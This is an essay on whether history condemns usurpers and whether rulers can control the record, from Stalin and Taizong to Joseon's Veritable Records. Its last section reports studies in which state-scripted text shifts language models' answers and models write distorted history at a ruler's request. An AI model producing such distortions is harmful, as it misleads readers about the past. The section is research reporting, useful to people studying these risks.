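Stalin inherited a state that Lenin's party had taken by force, and became its dictator by outmanoeuvring his colleagues. IBTimes UK's *Russians now see Stalin as greatest man in country's history* cites scholars' estimates that his regime executed more than a million people in political purges, and that millions more died in camps, famines and deportations. His case therefore severely tests whether people will excuse a ruler who did great harm.

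In July 2026, 59% of Russians told the Levada Center (2026), a Russian polling organisation, that they felt respect, sympathy or admiration for Stalin. A quarter were indifferent and slightly under a tenth viewed him negatively. 56% agreed that he had been a great leader, twice the share in 2016, and 11% disagreed, down from 36% in 1992. The trend matters more than the level. IBTimes UK reports that 12% named him as one of history's most outstanding people in 1989, when Russians were starting to learn about his crimes, and 38% did in 2017.

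Many of Stalin's admirers know about the deaths. DFRLab's *Stalin Revived and Admired in Russia* (2019) describes an earlier Levada poll in which 46% thought the achievements of his era justified its human losses, at least in part. People who give that answer believe that good results can vindicate a ruler. They are probably thinking mainly of the defeat of Nazi Germany, although the Carnegie Endowment (2021) argues that Stalin's preparations for that war, including mass arrests in the army just before it, were disastrous.

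Polls in an autocracy need some caution, because people may give whatever answer seems safe. According to PONARS Eurasia, professional sociologists criticised both Levada's 2019 poll on Stalin and its interpretation. But fear probably doesn't explain most of the rise in approval of Stalin, since nobody has to praise him to stay out of trouble. bne IntelliNews' *Russians have mixed feelings about Stalin, but only 2% condemn him* notes that Vladimir Putin has neither fully condemned nor fully rehabilitated Stalin.

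Ukraine was also part of the Soviet Union under Stalin and fought on the winning side in the Second World War. Dovhaniuk's *Poll* reports a June 2026 survey in which only 7% of Ukrainians called him a great leader and 62% rejected the description. Ukrainians have good reasons of their own to hate him, since the famine of 1932–33 killed millions of them and their country is now at war with Russia. Still, the contrast with Russia shows that a usurper may have no single posterity to fear or hope for, because the same man can have lasting and opposite reputations in neighbouring countries.

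The Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee gave its official verdict on Mao in a resolution on the party's history in June 1981, five years after he died. The committee blamed him for starting and leading the Cultural Revolution, which it called the most severe setback since the founding of the People's Republic, but concluded that his contributions far outweighed his mistakes. People often summarise this as "70% good, 30% bad", though the resolution contains no percentages. The committee also wrote fairly little about the famine after 1958, in which tens of millions died.

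Deng Xiaoping supervised the drafting. He had personal reasons to condemn Mao, who had purged him twice, but he told the drafters that discrediting Mao would mean discrediting the party and the state. This explains the verdict better than any weighing of Mao's good and bad acts. Mao had founded the government that judged him, and its leaders could not call him a usurper without raising doubts about their own right to rule. A usurper whose successors inherit his regime can expect some such protection, even from people who hated him. We can't infer from such a verdict how people whose authority doesn't depend on him would judge him.

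### Two South Korean generals

South Korea is a better test case because its citizens can freely judge the men who seized power there. Park Chung-hee and Chun Doo-hwan both took power in coups and ruled harshly, but the country has been a democracy since the late 1980s.

South Koreans judge Park Chung-hee and Chun Doo-hwan very differently. In a Gallup Korea poll of 1,000 adults in November 2025, 62% said Park had done many good things, according to Asia Business Daily's *Yoon Tops List as "Worst President Ever," Who Was Rated the Best?*. In the same poll, 68% said Chun had made many mistakes. In a survey for the National Assembly's research service in autumn 2026, interviewers visited 6,084 adults at home and asked them to rate each president separately. The Chinese news site ifeng (2026) reports that 56.4% felt favourably towards Park and 25.6% towards Chun.

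Park came third out of twelve presidents, half a percentage point behind Kim Dae-jung, a campaigner for democracy whom Park's agents had kidnapped in 1973. Park's average score out of 100 was higher than Kim's, at 55.5 to 54.1. Park had come to power in a coup that removed an elected government less than a year old.

This is the strongest single piece of evidence against the legacy argument's premise that history condemns usurpers. Machiavelli could blame intimidated writers for Caesar's good name, but intimidation cannot explain Park's reputation in South Korea in 2026. Some older respondents did learn their history in schools that Park's government ran, and Kim Min-jeong (2026) reports for the Korean site Wikitree that progressives reject him. But Park seized power and ruled until his death, and almost half a century later most people in a free country still think well of him.

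Chun's case supports the other side. The economy also grew quickly for most of his rule, but three-quarters of South Koreans do not view him favourably. Yoon Suk Yeol, the president who declared martial law, came last in the 2026 survey with 25.59%, statistically tied with Chun at 25.62%. South Koreans have not become indifferent to attacks on their democracy, since they condemn two of the three men and excuse only the one they credit with making them rich.

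### Historians and American presidents

Professional historians might be stricter judges than the public. No study seems to have asked them to rate a full list of people who seized power, but researchers have studied how they rate American presidents. That research can at least show how much events affect their ratings of lawful leaders.

Henderson and Gochenour (2012), in *War and Presidential Greatness*, tried to predict the scores that 65 historians gave American presidents in a survey. They used economic growth, years in office, scandals, assassination and other factors, then added the share of the population that died fighting during each presidency. Presidents with a higher share of war deaths got higher scores. Moving up one place in the ranking of deaths was associated with the same improvement in score as a rise of 1.8 percentage points in annual economic growth per person, a very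 large increase.

The result is fragile because, with only about forty presidents, two choices about how to count deaths can decide it. Henderson and Gochenour attributed the deaths in the War of Independence to Washington, though the war ended years before he became president, but they did not attribute Second World War deaths to Dwight Eisenhower. They admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. *Henderson and Gochenour on Presidential Greatness* (2012), a post on the economics blog Facts and Other Stubborn Things, reanalysed their data. It set Washington's figure to zero and gave James Buchanan, whom historians blame for failing to prevent the Civil War, the same number of deaths as Abraham Lincoln, and the relationship disappeared.

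The blog also offers a better explanation for any remaining link. Historians may admire presidents who made good decisions when much was at stake, which is also when many people die. Outside the Beltway's *War And The Presidency* adds that the wars in question were successful. Henderson and Gochenour found no separate effect of winning, but they note that Americans regard nearly all their wars as victories, so there are few defeats to compare. A later paper by Reilly and Geloso uses more data and finds that historians since 2000 have tended to reward presidents for intense wars, while the effect is weaker in rankings from the mid-to-late twentieth century. If that is right, the standards historians apply can shift within a few decades, and nobody can know which ones they will use in a century.

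By contrast, the students in the 37-country survey rated war leaders lower than scientists and humanitarians. Neither result is directly about usurpers, but the research on presidents suggests that expert judges will overlook a high death toll if they think the cause was good, and most usurpers say their cause is good.

### The ones nobody forgives

Some people who took over countries have become lasting symbols of evil. Hitler, who expected history to acquit him, came last in the survey of students. Pol Pot's Khmer Rouge captured Cambodia's capital in 1975, and well over a million people died under his rule in less than four years. He has hardly any defenders, and in 2018 a UN-backed court in Cambodia convicted two of his surviving colleagues of genocide.

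Vidkun Quisling killed far fewer people, but his name became a word for traitor. In April 1940, as German troops were invading Norway, he announced over the radio that he had taken over the government. The Norwegians shot him in 1945. His case suggests that helping a foreign enemy may be enough to bring lasting disgrace.

The fear that Tacitus hoped historians would inspire has some basis. Condemnation can last for generations, and in Hitler's case it extends across most of the world. An ambitious person who expected to be remembered like these men would have a strong reason to hold back, if he cared about his reputation at all. But few people planning to seize power expect to be remembered that way, because they don't intend to commit genocide or lose a war.

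### What separates the condemned from the excused?

People may condemn a usurper because he lost, because he killed too many people, because his opponents governed afterwards, or because the country stayed poor. The table compares six rulers on these four points.

| Ruler | How his rule ended | Killing | Who governed next | Economy | Verdict now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitler | Military defeat | Millions | His enemies | Recovery, then ruin | Condemned almost everywhere |
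| Pol Pot | Military defeat | Well over a million | A government that Vietnam installed | Collapse | Condemned almost everywhere |
| Chun | Left office, later convicted | Massacre at Gwangju | An ally, then civilian opponents | Fast growth | Mostly condemned |
| Park | Assassinated | Torture and executions of opponents | Another general | Fast growth | Mostly excused |
| Stalin | Died in power | Millions | His own party | Rapid industrialisation, with famine | Admired in Russia, condemned in Ukraine |
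| Mao | Died in power | Tens of millions, mostly through famine | His own party | Uneven, with famine | Official praise in China, with criticism |

Mass killing can't be the whole explanation, because Stalin and Mao were responsible for far more deaths than Chun. Economic growth can't be either, since South Korea's economy did well under both of its generals. Defeat fits the first two rows but does not always bring disgrace. Napoleon lost at Waterloo, and students around the world still give him a neutral rating.

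A failed coup in Moscow also counts against the idea that losers get the blame. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials tried to remove Gorbachev and gave up after three days. When the Levada Center asked Russians about it for the 35th anniversary, 53% said neither side had been right. Another 15% sided with the plotters, and only 7% with Boris Yeltsin and the democrats who had defeated them. In 2007 and 2008, Russians who took a side had favoured Yeltsin. Perhaps they changed their minds because of what followed his victory, since 22% now think the plotters mainly wanted to stop the Soviet Union from breaking up.

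Who governed afterwards is the explanation that best fits the six cases. It also fits comparisons between mainland China, Hong Kong and Taiwan, which share much of their culture but have had very different governments. In mainland China, 82% of the students belonged to the group that rated dictators and conquerors fairly well, compared with 36% in Hong Kong and 15% in Taiwan. Rulers who depend on a usurper's legacy have an interest in protecting it, and they can influence what schools teach about him.

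Even so, the evidence can't establish that later governments cause the verdicts. A usurper who loses a war or massacres his own citizens is more likely to be succeeded by his enemies, so the four explanations overlap. Six rulers are far too few to separate them, and I chose these six because they are famous.

A later government's condemnation of a ruler also may not last. Nikita Khrushchev, who led the same party as Stalin, denounced Stalin's crimes in 1956, but Stalin's reputation has since recovered.

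### What a well-read leader could expect

A leader who knew all this could not reasonably count on the blessings Napoleon looked forward to, but he could not be certain of condemnation either. Those he harmed, and probably their descendants, would condemn him. Many of those who prospered under him would excuse him, and people in distant countries might eventually have no strong opinion.

Posterity seems to punish usurpers more for what they do with power than for how they get it. That gives someone who cares about his reputation a good reason to avoid massacres and govern well, but a weaker reason not to seize power in the first place. The best evidence against this reading is Yoon Suk Yeol, whom South Koreans rate as badly as Chun Doo-hwan even though nobody died when Yoon declared martial law. But Yoon failed, so he never had the chance to win people over with results.

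The evidence doesn't support any precise value for s, the model's chance of condemnation after a successful seizure, but a leader could defend 0.3 about as easily as the original 0.6. At even odds of success, lowering s to 0.3 raises L, the weight he must give to condemnation before he holds back, only from 20 to 25, because most of his risk of disgrace comes from failing. If he is certain to succeed, L rises from 150 to 300, three times the value he puts on power.

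Someone who hoped history would excuse his seizure of power would have to choose his precedents carefully. Park Chung-hee took over a very poor country, and Augustus ended decades of civil war. Someone who overthrew the government of a rich and peaceful democracy would find it harder to argue that he had rescued anyone, and there is no successful modern case to show how later generations would judge him.

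## Can a ruler who succeeds control the historical record?

Governments that depend on a usurper tend to protect his name, so an ambitious person might hope to arrange the same protection for himself. If he could control what later generations knew about him, he wouldn't need their forgiveness. The legacy argument's fourth condition is that he expects those who judge him to be free, but a ruler with obedient officials and no independent press may have good reason to expect that they won't be. Several rulers tried to control the record long before AI, and some partly succeeded.

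### Taizong and the Xuanwu Gate

Li Shimin's father founded China's Tang dynasty in 618. Li Shimin was the family's best general, but his elder brother, Li Jiancheng, was crown prince. On 2 July 626, Li Shimin and a few followers ambushed Jiancheng and a younger brother, Li Yuanji, at the Xuanwu Gate, the northern entrance to the palace in Chang'an, as the two were on their way to see their father. *The Ghosts of Xuanwu Gate* (Sun, 2026) retells the official version, in which Li Shimin shot the crown prince himself and one of his generals killed Yuanji. The general then went in full armour, carrying a spear, to the emperor, who was boating on a lake, and told him that both princes had died for treason. The emperor handed over command of the army and abdicated two months later.

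Li Shimin, known to historians as Emperor Taizong, reigned for 23 years. According to *The Big Cats Will Play* (McMullen, 2013), China's traditional history ranks him near the top of its 559 listed sovereigns, largely because he is supposed to have welcomed criticism from his advisers.

Taizong clearly cared about his reputation. According to the *Essentials of Governance*, a collection of his court conversations, he told his ministers in 635 that he wanted the dynasty's achievements to shine for people who read its history several hundred years later. Two years later he refused an official's offer to collect his writings. He said that if his decisions had helped people, the historians would record them, and that was immortality enough. If he had done harm, he said, fine prose would only make later generations laugh at him.

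Court historians kept a daily diary of what the emperor said and did, and by custom he could not read it. According to Sun, Taizong first asked to see it in 635, just after his father died, and the historians refused. In 639 he asked Chu Suiliang, who was in charge of the diary, and said he wanted to learn from his mistakes. Chu answered that the historians recorded both good and bad so that rulers would avoid doing wrong, and that he had never heard of an emperor reading the record himself. Taizong asked whether Chu would write down something bad, and Chu said that it was his job. Another official, Liu Ji, added that a ruler's faults were like an eclipse, which everyone sees, so the whole country would remember them even if Chu wrote nothing.

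In 640 Taizong made the request to Fang Xuanling, the minister who supervised the official history. Fang gave the same explanation for the custom, but this time Taizong told him to compile something and submit it. Fang and his colleagues condensed the existing history into two chronicles, one for each reign so far. These were among the first Veritable Records, the authorised accounts of whole reigns that later dynasties also produced. *The Veritable Records (Shih-lu) (2009)*, a chapter on how the Tang wrote official history, treats them as essentially a Tang innovation. Taizong's insistence on reading the record of his own reign therefore helped start the genre.

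When Taizong reached the account of the day of the killings, he found the wording evasive. He told Fang that the Duke of Zhou had put his own brothers to death and made the Zhou dynasty safe, and that Ji You, a nobleman of the state of Lu, had poisoned his brother and brought Lu peace. He said his own act was of the same kind, because it protected the state and benefited the people. He added that the historians had no need to hide anything and should cut the empty phrases and write plainly. Another minister, Wei Zheng, praised this as perfectly impartial.

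The order was partly a demand for honesty, because Taizong wanted the killings stated openly. But he also supplied the reason for them, and he gave the order to a minister who had helped plan the ambush. No historian in that position could have written that the emperor had murdered his brothers to get the throne.

### What he changed and what survived

The version from before 640 is lost, so historians who suspect Taizong's editors of changing the record rely on contradictions with other sources. The official histories portray Jiancheng as a talentless womaniser, but Sun points out that he leads troops, plans battles and fights the Turks in a chronicle of the dynasty's founding by Wen Daya, a scribe who served the first emperor. The editors probably made Jiancheng look worse and exaggerated Taizong's part in the founding. The claim that Taizong's brothers were about to murder him at a banquet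 is also doubtful, because everyone who could have denied it was dead.

The record still includes the killings, the armed general in front of the old emperor, and the execution of the dead princes' sons. The story of how Taizong got to read the history also survives, along with the objections of the officials who tried to stop him. Readers have therefore always had enough information to condemn him.

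A less respectful tradition also existed outside the court. The China Project's *In the 7th century, a Chinese coup of Shakespearean proportions* (2021) mentions a tale, written down less than a century after the coup, in which Taizong has to answer for his conduct before the King of the Dead. A copy survived at Dunhuang, on the north-western frontier, in a cave that stayed sealed until about 1900.

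In the eleventh century, the historian Sima Guang warned that court historians could hardly have avoided exaggerating the dead princes' faults, and that readers should not accept the accounts "in their entirety". He used them anyway because he had nothing better. Sun reports that Sima's contemporaries disagreed about the blame. Fan Zuyu condemned Taizong for killing the heir to the throne, while Su Zhe blamed Taizong's father for preferring his eldest son to his ablest one. The Tang had fallen long before, so these men had no need to flatter its emperors. They knew what Taizong had done and suspected that he had tampered with the evidence, but he remained a model ruler.

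So Taizong's good name rests mostly on his having governed well after a bloody start, not on hiding the coup. But much of the evidence that he governed well comes from the same circle of people. McMullen explains that ambitious court scholars kept the record of the reign and turned Taizong's speech, which was that of a northern soldier, into elegant literary Chinese. An official named Wu Jing compiled the *Essentials of Governance* in 729, under Taizong's great-grandson. Scholars like Wu had good reason to stress how closely Taizong had listened to scholars, because they wanted their own emperor to do the same.

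McMullen's count of the conversations in Wu's book suggests a less flattering pattern. Taizong addresses his attendant officials as a group 86 times, nearly a quarter of them in the first two years of the era. Only ten of these addresses date from after 642, and none from after 645. He often thanked and rewarded a critic but ignored the advice.

*Ordering Tang China*, a study of a political anthology that Taizong commissioned, adds that he had a motive for listening to criticism early in his reign. Wei Zheng, his most outspoken critic, had worked for the murdered crown prince, so recruiting him could win over opponents and repair Taizong's image as a usurper who had killed his brothers. If this is right, concern for reputation improved his conduct, but only after he had taken the throne.

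### Korea's rule against royal readers

Joseon, the dynasty that ruled Korea from 1392, adopted the Veritable Records from China but tried to keep its kings from reading either the historians' drafts or the finished work. Historians attended the king's audiences and took notes, and they kept some of their drafts at home. After a king died, his successor opened an office to compile the record of the dead king's reign. When the compilers finished, they washed the ink off the drafts, partly to reuse the paper and partly to hide who had written what. The records cover almost five centuries in 1,893 volumes.

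The best-known entry concerns King Taejong. In 1404 he was chasing a roe deer on horseback when the horse stumbled and threw him, leaving him unhurt. He looked around and said not to let the historian know, but the historian wrote down both the fall and the remark.

Taejong was also a usurper, though people usually tell this as a funny story about an independent historian. In 1398 he killed two half-brothers, including the crown prince, in a coup very like Taizong's, and he became king in 1400. The historians annoyed him, and in 1401 he banished one of them, Min In-saeng, who had been caught eavesdropping on him and had told him that there was a heaven above the historian too. Even so, the system was strong enough that a riding accident embarrassed him.

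It was less effective for the account of the coup. Taejong had the record of his father's reign compiled while many participants were still alive, over the objections of younger historians, and put an ally in charge. The account says that the crown prince's chief supporter was plotting to kill Taejong and his full brothers, a claim many historians now doubt. Like Taizong, he is portrayed as striking first in self-defence.

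Taejong's son Sejong asked to read his father's record after its completion in 1431. His ministers objected that if he did, later kings would follow his example and revise what they disliked, and frightened historians would stop telling the truth. Sejong gave way, asked again in 1438, and gave way again. He was a secure and conscientious king with little to hide, so his restraint does not show that the rule against reading the record could have restrained a more determined king.

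The worst breach came in 1498. Kim Il-son, a historian, had included in his drafts an essay by his late teacher mourning an ancient Chinese ruler murdered by a subordinate. Kim's enemies told King Yeonsangun that the essay was really an attack on Sejo, the king's great-grandfather, who had taken the throne from his young nephew Danjong in 1455. Yeonsangun demanded the drafts, and officials gave him extracts. More than forty years after the coup, he still cared enough about how it was recorded to have Kim executed and the dead teacher's body dug up and beheaded.

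In 1506 Yeonsangun remarked that history was the only thing a ruler fears. If he meant it, he satisfied the first condition of the legacy argument better than almost anyone in this report. But the fear led him to attack historians and did not obviously make him kinder. His officials overthrew him some weeks later. The remark comes from the record of his reign, whose compilers described him as a monster, but they had the coup to justify, so their account should be read with some caution.

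The compilers also belonged to political factions, and several times a faction that came to power disliked the existing record and wrote a new one. Unlike Taizong's editors, these factions kept the old version alongside the revision, so readers can still compare the two.

Sejo's family kept his version of events in place for 241 years, then voluntarily gave up a large part of it. The record of his reign says that Danjong hanged himself in exile in 1457 and received a proper burial, but later accounts say that Sejo's men killed him or forced him to die. In 1698 King Sukjong, a descendant of Sejo, restored Danjong's title as king. By then nobody thought that Danjong's supporters could threaten the throne, and a king who wants loyal officials may gain from honouring men who died for a deposed king.

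### Burning the books of Cremutius Cordus

Cremutius Cordus died as a result of his trial for praising Caesar's assassins, but the history he wrote survived past the reign of the emperor Tiberius. According to Tacitus (*Annals* 4.34–35), two dependants of Sejanus, the powerful commander of Tiberius's guard, accused Cordus in AD 25 of calling Cassius the last of the Romans, an offence nobody had heard of before.

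In the speech that Tacitus gives him, Cordus recalls that earlier rulers had tolerated worse. Livy praised Pompey, Caesar's enemy, so warmly that Augustus called him a Pompeian but stayed his friend. When Cicero published a book praising another of Caesar's enemies, Caesar replied with a book of his own. Cordus argues that an insult fades if its target ignores it, while an angry response looks like an admission. He then left the Senate and starved himself to death. The senators ordered officials to burn his books, but people hid copies and later published them. Tacitus says this makes him want to laugh at the stupidity of rulers who think their power today can erase what the next generation remembers.

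In a letter of consolation to Cordus's daughter Marcia, Seneca credits her with saving the books. They reappeared under Caligula, who succeeded Tiberius in AD 37, so the ban worked for about twelve years. Seneca also says that Cordus forever condemned the men behind the killing lists that Augustus left out of his *Res Gestae*.

The ruler failed to destroy Cordus's history, but most of it was eventually lost through the caution of later editors and through neglect. The Roman teacher Quintilian, writing later in the first century, mentions that the copies then in circulation lacked the passages that had got Cordus into trouble. Today only a few fragments survive, because too few people kept copying the work. Readers now know of Cordus mainly because Tacitus described his trial, and Tacitus's own book survived by luck in very few manuscripts.

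### Does official teaching work?

A ruler who cannot destroy every unwelcome book may still decide what most people read at school. Any effect on their beliefs is hard to measure, because people who grow up under a regime differ from others in many ways besides their schooling. China provided an unusually good test when it introduced a new high-school curriculum between 2004 and 2010. Provinces adopted the new textbooks in different years, so students of the same age studied different books depending on where they lived.

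The economist Davide Cantoni and four colleagues used these differences in *Curriculum and Ideology* (2017). They used government documents to identify the beliefs the reform was meant to encourage, and checked that the new politics textbooks had changed to match. Then they surveyed about 2,000 undergraduates at Peking University. For each province, they compared students who started high school just before the change with those who started just after it, and compared that difference with the one in provinces that changed in other years. This controls for lasting differences between provinces and for trends that affected the whole country.

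Students who had used the new books thought better of China's system of government and trusted officials more. They were also more likely to regard China as already democratic and were more sceptical of free markets. The government had wanted all of these changes. The effects were a fraction of a standard deviation, so the books shifted average opinion but did not convert everybody. Students' views on some subjects, including the environment, changed little, and the evidence on whether their behaviour changed was mixed.

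The finding is impressive because these were some of the country's best students, with access to other sources of information, and both groups had grown up under the same government. The old and new books also differed much less than official teaching would differ from free teaching. But the study measured opinions about an existing political system a few years after students read the books, so we cannot infer from it whether a textbook could make people admire a particular usurper, or whether the admiration would last once a new government printed different books.

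### Khrushchev's speech

Few rulers have controlled the record as thoroughly as Stalin. By the late 1930s he decided what Soviet schools taught, what publishers printed and which faces stayed in photographs. Party members studied an official history that he had edited. Yet the official version began to collapse within three years of his death in March 1953.

On 25 February 1956 Stalin's successor as party leader, Nikita Khrushchev, spoke for about four hours to a closed session of the party's congress. He described mass arrests of loyal communists, confessions extracted by torture, and Stalin's failure to prepare for the German invasion. He also said that Stalin, while correcting the draft of his official biography, had added praise of himself in his own handwriting, including a sentence saying that he never showed the slightest hint of vanity.

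Khrushchev had political reasons to expose Stalin's crimes. Rivals such as Vyacheslav Molotov and Lazar Kaganovich had been closer to Stalin than he had, and in 1957 their part in the killings helped him drive them from power. Millions of prisoners and their families also wanted an explanation, and it was safer to give one than to wait for somebody else to do it. He left out the arrests he had approved himself in Moscow and Ukraine.

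He also praised Stalin for defeating his rivals in the 1920s. Like the Chinese leaders who later judged Mao, he could condemn how his predecessor used power but could not challenge that predecessor's claim to it.

Copies abroad mattered twice. In the early 1920s Lenin dictated a letter recommending that the party remove Stalin as general secretary. Stalin suppressed it at home, but *The New York Times* printed it in 1926, and thirty years later Khrushchev had it handed out to the delegates. Khrushchev's own speech was supposed to stay inside the party, but a Polish journalist, Wiktor Grajewski, borrowed a copy in Warsaw and took it to the Israeli embassy. The text reached the United States, where the State Department released it in June 1956. The Soviet government did not publish it until 1989.

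In March 1956, crowds in Tbilisi, the capital of Stalin's native Georgia, protested against the denunciation of Stalin, which they saw as an insult to his memory. Soldiers killed some of them. Many of the protesters were students who still believed what they had learned about Stalin at school, even though the state had stopped teaching it. The persistence of such beliefs may be one reason his reputation could later recover.

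### What control has needed

The table compares these cases. The last column gives the first clear break in each official version. Most of these breaks were only partial.

| Ruler | What he controlled | What escaped him | When the official version broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taizong | The official history and its editors | The killings themselves, Wen Daya's chronicle, a popular tale | Within a century in popular stories, by the eleventh century among historians |
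| Sejo | The compilers of his reign's record | Private drafts and the memory of his nephew's supporters | 1698, under his own descendant |
| Tiberius | The Senate and the courts | Copies that Cordus's daughter and others hid | About AD 37, when he died |
| Stalin | Archives, schools, publishers and historians | Lenin's letter abroad, the memories of survivors | 1956, three years after his death |

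A ruler who wanted to control the record had to hold the archives, or at least choose who used them. He needed historians who would write what he wanted, and schools or some other way to spread their work. He also had to stop anyone from keeping a different account out of his reach, which was nearly impossible while other states existed. The anthology that Taizong commissioned is a harmless example. *Ordering Tang China* explains that it disappeared in China around the fourteenth century and came back from Japan centuries later. A book that an emperor wanted destroyed could have survived in the same way.

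Each of these requirements also depended on people. Anyone who copied the approved version, searched houses for the forbidden one or taught the children could remember, hide or smuggle something. When Japan invaded in 1592, Joseon's officials learned how useful spare copies are. The court had kept the Veritable Records in four places, and three of the sets burned. Local scholars carried the fourth into the mountains, and the court later made new copies from it.

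A usurper's hardest problem after death was his successors, because he could not ensure that they would still need his good name. If each new ruler had, to use an invented figure, a 20% chance of finding it useful to expose him, the official version would have an 80% chance of surviving the first succession, about 33% of surviving five (0.8^5) and about 11% of surviving ten. Real successions are not independent, since a dynasty may protect its founder for generations and then fall all at once. Still, even a fairly small risk at each succession adds up, and a usurper's good name can last a thousand years only if no ruler in that time discredits him.

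These cases may make control look weaker than it was, because we know of them only through evidence that survived. A ruler who destroyed every trace of a crime would not be among them. Some erasures were nearly complete. After the pharaoh Akhenaten died in the fourteenth century BC, later kings pulled down his monuments and left him off their lists of rulers, and he stayed almost unknown until archaeologists investigated his ruined capital in the nineteenth century. Nearly as much has been lost about the losers at the Xuanwu Gate. We know that Jiancheng died there, but no account by him or his followers survives to explain what he had been planning.

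How much this weakens the legacy argument depends on which later generations a leader has in mind. A leader who wanted his grandchildren's generation to admire him could reasonably have hoped for this, as long as his heirs stayed in power and found him useful. Censorship was not a reliable way to influence readers a thousand years later, but a leader who cared about them might still have hoped to succeed as Taizong did, by governing well and having gifted writers describe it, even though the murders stayed in the historical record.

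## How does AI change who writes the history?

Earlier rulers who wanted to control the record depended on historians, teachers, censors and archivists, any of whom might keep a copy of a forbidden text. AI systems could do much of these people's work. They can already answer a schoolchild's question about a dead president and write his encyclopedia entry, and they could sort his papers. Someone who controlled such systems might need far fewer helpers than Taizong or Stalin did to shape how later generations judged him. But AI also produces evidence and makes old evidence easier to search, so a usurper's past might be harder to hide.

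### Judgements that AI systems already pass on

A large language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text that answers questions and writes prose, can portray a historical figure favorably or unfavorably even when no one asks for an opinion. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, measured this in 19 models from eight countries. In November and December 2024 they asked each model to describe 3,991 politically important people in each of the United Nations' six official languages that it supported. They then asked the same model, in a new conversation, how positively each description portrayed the person.

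The ratings varied with the region where the company was based and with the language of the question. In an earlier version of the paper, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) compared Chinese models answering in Chinese with American models answering in English. The Chinese models rated Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders much more favorably, with some exceptions, while the American models rated Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favorably. University students in mainland China and Hong Kong had divided in a similar way over dictators and conquerors.

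The team did not try to decide which ratings were fair, and could not separate the effect of a company's choices from the effect of the text it happened to use. Companies have replaced most of these models since 2024, but newer research has found a similar pattern and identified one likely cause.

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the Chinese-language part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training language models, with about 730,000 articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 3.1 million of the Chinese-language documents, or 1.64%, shared long passages with those articles, roughly 41 times as many as came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known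 government or news site, so a company that excluded those sites would still collect most of the official text.

To test whether this material changes a model's answers, the researchers further trained Llama 2, a model that anyone can download. Once it had been trained on 6,400 government-scripted articles, almost 80% of its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's. Training on other Chinese text had a weaker effect. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the version trained on scripted news answered no and referred to a "people's democracy".

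Waight and colleagues also compared 37 countries whose main language has few speakers elsewhere. Where the press was less free, commercial models described the regime more favourably in the country's own language. This is a correlation, and the researchers say that none of their six studies is decisive alone. They repeated three of the studies, including the 37-country comparison, on the newest models available at publication and got the same results.

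Models that search the web seem to have the same problem. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) examined 2,961 citations that AI systems gave in 16 countries when answering in the national language. The systems cited state-controlled outlets 1.65 times as often as commercial outlets with the same share of web traffic. State media also makes up 17.8% of the web text in Uyghur, which is spoken mainly in western China, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026).

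In the past, a suppressed account could survive abroad, as Lenin's letter about Stalin did. Official accounts can now spread abroad too, through AI systems, and reach people who would never open a state newspaper. A ruler who controls only his own country's press can therefore influence how foreign AI systems describe him, though he can't stop them from describing his crimes as well. At home, he can also regulate AI companies. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* explains that Chinese regulations already require these companies to restrict politically sensitive content.

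### Asking for a false account

None of this shows what a model would do if its owner wanted it to tell a particular lie. *Do LLMs Rewrite History?* (Ortu, Yook and colleagues, 2026) tested five small and mid-sized models on 500 contested events from 45 countries and regions. For each event, it paired the mainstream scholarly account with a distorted version that a government or political movement had promoted. The models wrote eleven kinds of text about the events, including newspaper articles, book chapters and museum labels. Three other AI systems then decided by majority vote whether each text was closer to the scholarly account.

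| Model | Non-factual answers, neutral request | Non-factual answers, distortion requested |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-3-mini | 10.6% | 83.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.9% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 21.4% | 96.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 31.6% | 96.9% |

One of the neutral requests was for a museum label about a major Soviet industrial accident in 1957. That year a tank of nuclear waste exploded in the Urals, and Soviet officials concealed the explosion. A model instead wrote about a fictitious dam burst that swept away villages.

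The percentages for neutral requests overstate how often the models gave false accounts. An answer could fail by softening ugly details or by treating both versions as equally respectable, and some failed answers still stated the main facts. The AI judges' verdicts differed a good deal, with one failing 8% of GPT-4.1-mini's neutral answers and another failing 28%. No professional historians helped write the reference accounts. The strongest models of late 2026 might do better than these five.

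The results for requested distortion matter more in the case of a usurper, because he would be giving the instructions. Taizong's historians resisted for five years before he got to read a version of the court diary. The five models showed very little such resistance. A company could train its models to refuse requests to distort the record, but whoever controlled the company could order it to undo that training.

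An account can be slanted without containing anything false. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,912 Americans that used summaries of the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led to ethnic studies departments. Some participants read Wikipedia's summaries. Others read accurate summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the researchers had either given no instruction about outlook or told to adopt a liberal or conservative one. Everyone then answered questions about related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

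Readers of the ordinary AI summaries averaged 3.57, compared with 3.47 for readers of Wikipedia. The effect was small (d = 0.14) and not statistically significant among liberals, moderates or conservatives taken separately. Deliberately liberal summaries moved opinion twice as far (d = 0.28), and did so in all three groups. Conservative summaries moved it slightly the other way, mainly among conservatives.

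These effects are modest, like those of China's textbook reform. The experiment covered two events and one model, and participants gave their opinions straight after reading. A usurper would need the effect to last, but the experiment doesn't show whether it fades within a week or grows over years of asking the same system about the past.

### Musk's encyclopedia

Grokipedia is the closest any company has come so far to having its AI write a history of everything. Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI, launched it in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles, and it has since grown to more than six million. Musk wanted a rival to Wikipedia, which he considers too liberal. The company's language model, Grok, writes the articles, often starting from Wikipedia's text. Readers can only suggest changes, which Grok accepts or rejects.

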